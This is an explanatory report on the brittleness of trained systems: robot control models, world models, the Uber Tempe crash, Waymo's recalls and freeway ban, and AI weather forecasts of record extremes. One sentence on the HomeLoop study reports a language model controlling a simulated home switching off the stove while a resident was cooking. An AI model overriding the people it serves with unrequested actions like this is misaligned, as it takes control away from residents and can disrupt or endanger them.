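Zheng and colleagues also tried the guidance on a physical arm that had to pick up a yellow cube. The same trained model succeeded in 25 of 50 attempts without the guidance and 46 of 50 with it. From one of the five starting positions, it succeeded in none of ten attempts without the guidance and eight of ten with it.

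Training on disturbed scenes also helps, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 67.9% to 79.5% across all seven kinds of change. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% after camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses.

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 received extra training on 800 demonstrations with five kinds of disturbance and 800 ordinary ones. Its average success on tasks left out of this training rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success after camera changes was still only 20.8%.

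### Predicting the result before moving

A robot could also avoid mistakes by predicting the results of its movements. In a learned world model, an encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates how those numbers will change after a given action. A planner then tries many sequences of actions inside the model and picks one whose predicted result is close to the goal. The planner can find movements that nobody demonstrated, but it depends on an encoder and a predictor that both learned from examples.

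Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested world models on a simulated task of pushing a block into position. A planner using one of them, LeWorldModel, succeeded 50.8% of the time in the usual scene. Success fell to 22.0% when the block had a new colour and to 6.0% when the background had a new colour, although colour has no effect on how a block moves. With DINO-WM, whose encoder had already been trained on other images, a new block colour hardly lowered the success rate, but that rate was only 20.0% in the usual scene.

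A world model may also be poor at distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), one model's predictions separated the two with an AUC of 0.634 for opening and closing drawers and doors, where guessing gives 0.5. Broader training raised the AUC to 0.839. Training that concentrated on grasps made the model's predictions change more when actions were altered, but the robot then opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts instead of 28.

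### Physical robots in unfamiliar homes

The results from real homes are more encouraging than those from LIBERO. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. *π0.5* (2025) reports tests in three real homes not included in the training data. The robots consistently succeeded at jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, many of which took two to five minutes.

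The company also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of examples the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. Variety in the training data seems to matter here much as it did for image classifiers.

π0.5 can tidy a stranger's kitchen but miss a displaced object in the LIBERO benchmark, partly because the versions that researchers test on LIBERO have usually had further training on its demonstrations, which show little variety. The home tests were also easier in some ways, because the tasks resembled those in training and nobody deliberately disturbed the robots.

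Other systems still do worse in unfamiliar homes. In the simulated households of *HomeLoop* (2026), the language model Gemma directs a robot and the home's connected devices. It completed 42.0% of its tasks in ten new homes, compared with 60.3% for the same tasks in the main test house. A scripted program had completed every task in the new homes, so they were all possible. In seven of the eight homes where the situation came up, Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was cooking, which it had never done in the main house.

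High scores in simulation poorly predict success rates on physical robots. *LM-X* (2026) compares models on seven physical tasks after each received the same task-specific training. π0.5 succeeded in 36.4% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 50.7%. On the undisturbed simulated tasks in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, they scored 93.3% and 90.4%, so their ranking also changed. The physical tasks included precise insertion and used different robots, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of moving from simulation to physical robots.

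Some skill carries over. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model trained only in simulation succeeded in 18 of 30 trials when it first controlled a physical two-armed robot. A version trained only on LIBERO succeeded in 7, and the original model in none. The best version had practised the two kinds of task in simulation with a different robot, so its advantage over the LIBERO version doesn't come only from broader training. None of the three picked up an air pump, which the robot knocked over in all six attempts.

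## Driverless cars in unusual street scenes

Unlike a laboratory robot, which can usually retry a failed task, a driverless car has to cope with whatever happens in public traffic. In March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how its software had classified her in the last seconds before the crash.

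### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software and an operator in the driver's seat. It was night, but the road was dry and had street lighting. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was traveling at about 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and it repeatedly changed her classification.

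| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
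| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it lost the record of a woman crossing steadily. When a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the goal made the prediction wrong. The software gave vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car instead of crossing in front of it.

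WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More precisely, the software assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted that the pedestrian would cross from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

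The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car was still doing 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact.

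Those limits allowed a deceleration of up to 7 metres per second squared, increasing by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. A car braking from 45 mph within those limits needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The software therefore had about three and a half seconds after first detecting Herzberg to work out where she was going and still stop in time.

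The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software mishandled the detection. More training examples of people pushing bicycles might have helped it label her more consistently. But Uber had also designed the software to discard an object's history when its label changed, to assume that bicycles keep to their lane, and to wait a second before braking. Uber later changed the software to keep that history and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a crash.

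### Operational design domains

Uber allowed its software to drive only on routes it had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. Such limits make up an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate. A developer can choose the roads, speeds and weather, but can't control what other people do there. Herzberg crossed the road in conditions that fell within Uber's domain.

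Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market in driverless taxis. In November 2025 it expanded its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, its cars had trouble with school buses, a blackout, floodwater, roadworks and police officers. Waymo's recall filings describe what went wrong in several of these failures. A recall here usually means a software update or a new restriction, and the cars don't have to go to a garage.

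### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 more cases, including one in which a student was still in the road.

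The cars often slowed or stopped for the school bus but set off again too early, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's software tries not to block "priority vehicles", which include buses. A release in August 2025 changed how it predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved the car on to make room. It had made a wrong prediction and ranked the rule against blocking a bus above the rule to stop for one, though both rules are sensible in most traffic.

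In November 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that waiting for the bus takes priority over making room. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Another violation occurred on 12 January 2026, according to a preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This time the car had been right to stop, and a person gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

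In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo installed it. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* links the event to severe weather in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove in anyway.

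Waymo's driverless cars chose the wrong action when they met floods. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for a potentially impassable flood on faster roads. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, but it is hard to judge when a puddle has become a flood.

Waymo's interim remedy, which covered 3,791 cars, narrowed the operational design domain (the conditions in which the cars are allowed to drive) without changing that judgement. Weather controls and map changes kept the cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This works only if the forecast and the map show the danger before a car arrives. In May, Waymo also paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

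### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Roadworks can put people in a lane that was open on a car's last trip. Waymos in Phoenix drove past closure signs on freeway ramps and into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven more Waymos drove between the cones that closed a freeway lane near San Francisco.

A passenger, Elliot Slade, had a similar ride that month. He told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up".

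In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes these incursions to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo writes that the cars in the Phoenix cases did not recognise the closure signs, so those were failures of perception. It leaves both explanations open for the cases near San Francisco. A car that moves between cones to avoid another hazard may well have detected the cones.

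The update, which reached all the driverless cars by 29 June, dealt with both faults by improving recognition and giving construction zones a higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which is useful because it doesn't require a confident detection. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

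The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, including one in which three Waymos entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrections by Waymo. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

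Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too. On 19 November, it filed a recall over closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had no finished remedy as of the next day. The recall covers 4,488 cars, according to AutoSpies.

### Police officers who override the rules

California's DMV also cited a Waymo's encounter with a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a rolling roadblock, one or more police cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding back traffic so that workers can clear something from the road ahead. The Waymo tried to get past. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

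Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, says he had never heard of a rolling roadblock when he moved to California. The first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police, because an officer swerving with lights on obviously doesn't want to be overtaken. A system that fails here is brittle in a way any driver can recognise, because a person who understands what police officers do can respond correctly without having seen the manoeuvre before.

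It isn't clear which part of the Waymo's software failed. The car may have treated the police car as an erratically driven vehicle and moved away for safety, or it may have recognised the emergency lights but had no suitable response.

More is known about the recall that Waymo filed on the same day over hand signals. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies's summary of the filing. The car had recognised the signal but apparently stopped following it once the officer was out of sight, whereas a human driver knows that an order to wait still applies when the officer is hidden. Uber's software had a related fault when it discarded Herzberg's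 earlier positions. Waymo completed an update for the hand-signal problem on 6 November.

### Whether these scenes are rare

Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September 2025 school-bus incident an "edge case". In a July 2026 letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" (NHTSA, 2026). He complained that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the inability to deal with such scenes a "functional insufficiency".

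Part of the disagreement is about whether to count encounters per driver or across a whole fleet. Suppose a car meets a police officer directing traffic once every 100,000 miles. An American who drives 12,000 miles a year would see this about once every eight years and might call it rare. NHTSA estimated in 2025 that Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week, so the fleet would have about 20 such encounters a week.

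Morrison's argument is stronger for these scenes. School buses run every school day, and a developer can film them, stage them with actors or simulate them. The freeway problems were also foreseeable. At the press event before Waymo's freeway launch, its software engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. "Edge case" better describes something nobody had thought to prepare for, such as the overturned trailer.

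### Whether missing training data was the cause

Waymo's recall filings don't support blaming its failures on gaps in the training data, which is how Koopman explained the trailer crash. In the filings on school buses, flooding and construction zones, the field for the cause of the defect is blank, and Waymo doesn't mention training data elsewhere.

Missing training data is a more plausible explanation for some of these defects than for others. It is a poor explanation for the school-bus fault, which appeared after a change to software that had already been driving among school buses, and for the flood, where the car detected the hazard. It best fits the unrecognised ramp closures in Phoenix, since a network trained on few such signs might well miss them. But a sign can also go unnoticed because something blocks the view or because another part of the software ignores a correct detection.

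Gaps in the training data could also cause the failure at a later stage, even if the cameras identify every police car correctly. If a developer trains the prediction or planning software on recorded driving, the recordings may lack examples of drivers waiting behind a rolling roadblock. Only Waymo could test this, for instance by adding such examples and measuring what changes.

### Waymo's crash record

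In late 2025, the same company reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. According to Potter, it has more recently claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. The researchers, most of them Waymo employees, took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA and divided them by the miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven, matched to the same kinds of vehicle, road and place. The matching matters because a city street has more crashes per mile than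 a rural highway.

The comparison has weaknesses. It relies on mileage figures from Waymo itself. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so a fair human benchmark has to add an uncertain number of missing ones. Serious injuries are more likely to be reported, so the results for them are more trustworthy. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a driverless car can crash less often than that average without being as safe as a careful, sober driver. The paper's data end in January 2025, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

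Nevertheless, NPR reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company added cars, but that crashes per million miles were falling.

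Some critics accept the numbers but disagree with the standard applied to driverless cars. In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, says the cars "need to be held to a higher standard" than people.

### How a safer car can fail where people don't

Like a test score, a crash rate is an average that mostly reflects ordinary cases. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, whatever the scene. Suppose a driverless car has 0.2 per million miles in ordinary traffic but 20 per million in unusual scenes, which make up 0.1% of its miles. Its overall rate is

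0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.22 crashes per million miles

The car has 78% fewer crashes overall than human drivers but is 20 times as dangerous in unusual scenes. Replacing human drivers with it would prevent many injuries, but the police would still be right to complain about how it handles those scenes.

Driverless cars have an advantage over human drivers because they don't drink, text or fall asleep, which are common causes of crashes on familiar roads in good weather. Rolling roadblocks are rare, so whether a car recognises their purpose hardly affects its average crash rate.

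The crash record also omits most of the failures described above. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, so those incidents don't count toward its crash rate. This is partly because the cars kept avoiding the objects around them even when they had misjudged the situation. Luck also played a part, since a construction worker could have been stepping into the lane.

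A list of Waymo's incidents gives little idea of whether people do better in these scenes, or by how much, without data on how often human drivers fail in the same scenes. Human drivers pass school buses too, as the five other vehicles in Austin did, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the recall.

### The long tail

Unusual street scenes form a long tail, meaning that there are very many kinds, each rare but together common. With so many kinds, repairing each failure after it happens will not soon be enough.

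Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual scene, and a fleet meets each kind once per 10 million miles on average. It then meets one or another of them at a rate of

10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/1,000

or once every 1,000 miles. If the scenes turn up at random, the share of kinds that the fleet has not yet seen after m miles is

e^(−m / 10 million)

After 10 million miles, the chance that a given kind of scene has never appeared is e⁻¹, or 37%, so about 3,700 of the 10,000 kinds remain unseen. The fleet still encounters a new kind about every 2,700 miles. At two million miles a week, that is about 740 new scenes a week, even if the developer has fixed every past failure.

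With more driving, the fleet would eventually see every kind of unusual scene in this example. After 100 million miles, a total that Waymo passed in July 2025, the expected number of unseen kinds is below one. Real streets may have many more kinds, each much rarer. If there are a million kinds, each turning up once per billion miles, the fleet still meets an unusual scene every 1,000 miles. But after 100 million miles, 90% of the kinds are still unseen, and new ones turn up almost as often as at the start. A developer can't tell the two cases apart from the first few thousand miles of driving, because unusual scenes are equally frequent in both.

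The calculation overstates the difficulty in one way, because a car doesn't need to have seen a scene to handle it. Stopping for any large object in the road covers many kinds of scene, and most new scenes resemble old ones in the ways that matter. But the calculation is too optimistic in other ways. One encounter may not be enough to learn from, as the repeated construction-zone failures suggest. The tail also grows whenever the operational design domain expands. Waymo's years on city streets gave it little practice with freeway lane closures, and its first recorded freeway incursion came five months after it opened its freeway service to the public.

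### How many miles a safety claim needs

Test driving can't settle the matter quickly either. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated the necessary distances in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than the human one, the car has to drive far enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

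m = ln 20 / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

This is the best case, with no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. It would take about 11 billion miles to show that the car causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers do.

Waymo can support a claim about injuries with far fewer miles than a claim about deaths, because injuries are much more common and its claimed reductions are much larger than 20%. At the human rate, only about one death would be expected in the 100 million miles it had driven by July 2025.

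These figures hold only if the car stays the same, but its software changes every few weeks or months. Strictly, the miles driven before August 2025 were evidence about software that did not yet have the school-bus fault. A developer can reasonably assume that most of a car's behaviour carries over from one release to the next, but that assumption needs to be tested. A change to how the car predicts other people's intentions evidently had effects that Waymo did not catch in testing.

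### One blackout and a whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

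A car could also request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. This caused few problems early in the blackout. A Waymo director told city officials, at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that by evening the requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them. Fortune (2025) describes cars standing with their hazard lights on, some in the middle of intersections.

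City officials cited nearly 1,600 Waymo stoppages of at least two minutes during the outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives the figure as over 1,500 stalled cars, but the number of cars may be lower, since one car could stop several times. People had to move at least 63 cars by hand. Waymos held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

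A small change in each car's behaviour can stop most of a fleet. Suppose 800 cars share 40 remote workers, who take half a minute per question and so can answer 80 a minute. On a normal day, each car asks once every 20 minutes, so 40 questions arrive each minute and hardly any car waits for a free worker. In a blackout, the cars still work but drive more cautiously, and each asks for help after every four minutes of driving. The workers can still answer only 80 questions a minute, and each answer allows four minutes of driving, so at most 80 × 4 = 320 cars can be moving at any time. The other 480 stand still, each for about six minutes per question.

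Dark traffic lights confuse human drivers too, but human drivers don't all depend on the same office or react the same way. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of freezing at a dark intersection. About ten will freeze, and the rest can steer around them. If one program drives all 1,000 cars instead, suppose there is a 1% chance that it contains a fault that makes it freeze there. The expected number of frozen cars is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none will freeze and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. Tests of single cars would give the same failure rate in both cases.

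Waymo's construction-zone incidents were clustered in the same way. Twelve of the 13 in the recall filing happened on two days, because if one car misreads a closure, the next car to reach it will probably misread it too. An estimate that treated the 13 incidents as independent would understate the chance of several cars entering the same work site.

Waymo responded to the blackout by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when the service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the engineering standard for automated vehicles should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state when a car can't continue, because stopping in a busy lane may make things worse.

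Shared software also spreads repairs quickly. The school-bus update reached all 3,067 cars in 12 days. Faults can spread almost as fast. The release that caused the school-bus problem was in wide use by mid-September 2025, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Developers can limit this risk by trying each release on a few cars first, which catches faults that show up in ordinary driving. But a small trial is unlikely to coincide with a citywide blackout, and a few cars can't overload an office that serves the whole fleet.

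## Weather beyond the historical record

Weather is a good test of what a trained system does when a situation is more extreme than anything in its data. Physics-based models provide an independent standard, because they forecast the same storms and heatwaves without learning from examples of them. A bad forecast of a record heatwave isn't brittleness in the strict sense, because the task was never easy for people, who can't look at today's weather map and see how hot London will be in four days.

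### Learning the weather and calculating it

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves equations that describe how that state changes. The leading example is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The equations stay the same when conditions pass a historical record, so the model can produce a temperature that nobody has ever measured.

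An AI weather model usually learns from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model. Each training example pairs the state of the world's atmosphere, x, with its state a few hours later, and the network learns a function M such that

x(t + 6 hours) ≈ M(x(t))

An AI weather model that predicts six hours ahead can produce a five-day forecast by running 20 times, each time starting from its previous prediction. AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as physics-based ones, and on average their forecasts are often at least as accurate. But their training data typically cover only about 40 years. A storm that hits a given place once every 150 years on average has about a 77% chance of not appearing there in the training data.

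### Training without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) made strong tropical cyclones unprecedented for an AI model called FourCastNet by removing them from its training data. Tropical cyclones range from Category 1 to Category 5, and the lower the air pressure at the centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers deleted every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another on data that had lost a quarter of its samples at random but kept the strong cyclones.

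They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, each with a pressure below 970 hPa. The two versions that had trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. In forecasts by the version that had not, storms strengthened little once they approached 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any in the training data when the forecast began, this version predicted that it would weaken.

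For Hurricane Lee in 2023, this version forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. It forecast the storms' paths and global weather about as well as the other versions did, so the usual tests would not have revealed the weakness.

The training data still included very low pressure, in strong storms outside the tropics. Those storms didn't help the model, probably because they work differently. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air. Low pressure also goes with strong wind much more reliably in the tropics.

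Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Sun and colleagues trained one version of the network without strong cyclones in the western Pacific and another without those in the North Atlantic. Each correctly forecast that the Category 5 storms in the ocean whose strong cyclones it had not seen would strengthen, in many cases to pressures well below 970 hPa. Both did worse overall than the version trained on all the data, although the one without strong Pacific cyclones matched it on three of 13 Pacific storms. The network evidently learned something that applied to both oceans, even though its inputs contain implicit information about location that could have let it learn a separate rule for each.

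Adding physical laws to the training is a common proposal for making such models more reliable. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds in a cyclone approximately satisfy

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, to much the same degree whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. The broken balance therefore can't explain why only one version failed, and enforcing the balance might not fix that version.

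### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide. The highest 12-hour total for that square in the training data of three leading AI models was 33 mm. Two of the models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately.

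In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an AI model could predict Dubai's unprecedented rainfall. In extrapolation, the model infers it from weaker storms around Dubai. In translocation, the model applies what it learned from storms of the same kind elsewhere that were at least as heavy. The training data contained many such storms from other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, so Dubai's rainfall was unprecedented only for the region.

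To find out which explanation was right, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in similar storms outside the Dubai area and left Dubai's history unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure pattern correctly. The cap should not have mattered if GraphCast had been extrapolating from local storms.

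This is strong evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns about rainfall in one region to another. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the altered data falsely showed storms of this kind stopping at 30 mm, rather than simply leaving out the heavy ones. Training from scratch without the heavy storms would be a cleaner test, but it would take far more compute.

GraphCast also underpredicts extreme rain that is within the range of its training data. For five storms that each brought about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although the training data contained similar storms with up to 126 mm. Part of the reason is smoothing. Training penalises a forecast twice if it puts a small area of intense rain slightly in the wrong place, once for the rain it missed and once for the rain it wrongly predicted, so it favours weaker, more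 spread-out forecasts. Smoothing also affects a third model, FuXi, which forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Because the one-day forecast was so much higher, the rarity of such rain in FuXi's training data can't be the main reason for the low five-day forecast.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Cyclones and one rainstorm are a narrow basis for judging AI forecasts of extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can produce many heat records.

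GraphCast and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all of that year's weather over land, as did a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, for wind. But HRES did better than all three on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if a soft cap held their forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

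### What scoring only the records rewards

Even a perfect average would produce the growing errors, so they don't by themselves show that there is a cap. Suppose the best available information leaves four equally likely temperatures for a city, 36, 38, 40 and 42 °C, and the old record is 41 °C. The table compares three ways of forecasting here.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Mean squared error, record days only |
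|---|---|---|
| The average, 39 °C | 5 | 9 |
| Always 42 °C | 14 | 0 |
| One of the four at random | 10 | 14 |

Over all days, no single number is a better forecast than the average. On the record days, however, the average is always 3 °C too low, while a forecaster who predicts a record every time appears perfect. Scoring only the days that turned out extreme rewards exaggeration, because the false alarms all fall on days that aren't scored. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

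The example also explains why the errors grow. If the old record were 39 °C, the record days would include those that reach 40 °C, and on those days the average would be only 2 °C too low. The shortfall increases as the selected days become more extreme, even though the forecast is the same and has no cap.

GraphCast and similar models learn by minimising squared or absolute errors, which pushes their forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model and represents one possible future. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, argue that this difference makes comparing the two unfair. They are right that the AI models' understatement doesn't prove a defect, but the last row of the table shows that the difference can't fully explain why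 HRES did better. A run drawn at random from the possible futures has a larger expected squared error than their average, even on record days. HRES must also have gained from something else, such as exaggeration, better information or a favourable choice of reference data, or the AI forecasts must have been worse than a good average.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three AI models on records in 2022, counting false alarms as well as misses, and found exaggeration in the heat forecasts. Zhongwei Zhang was also the lead author of the study of records.

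| Model | Heat records missed | Forecast heat records that did not occur | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES correctly forecast the most heat records but also produced the most false alarms. It forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so its advantage there probably doesn't come from forecasting records too often.

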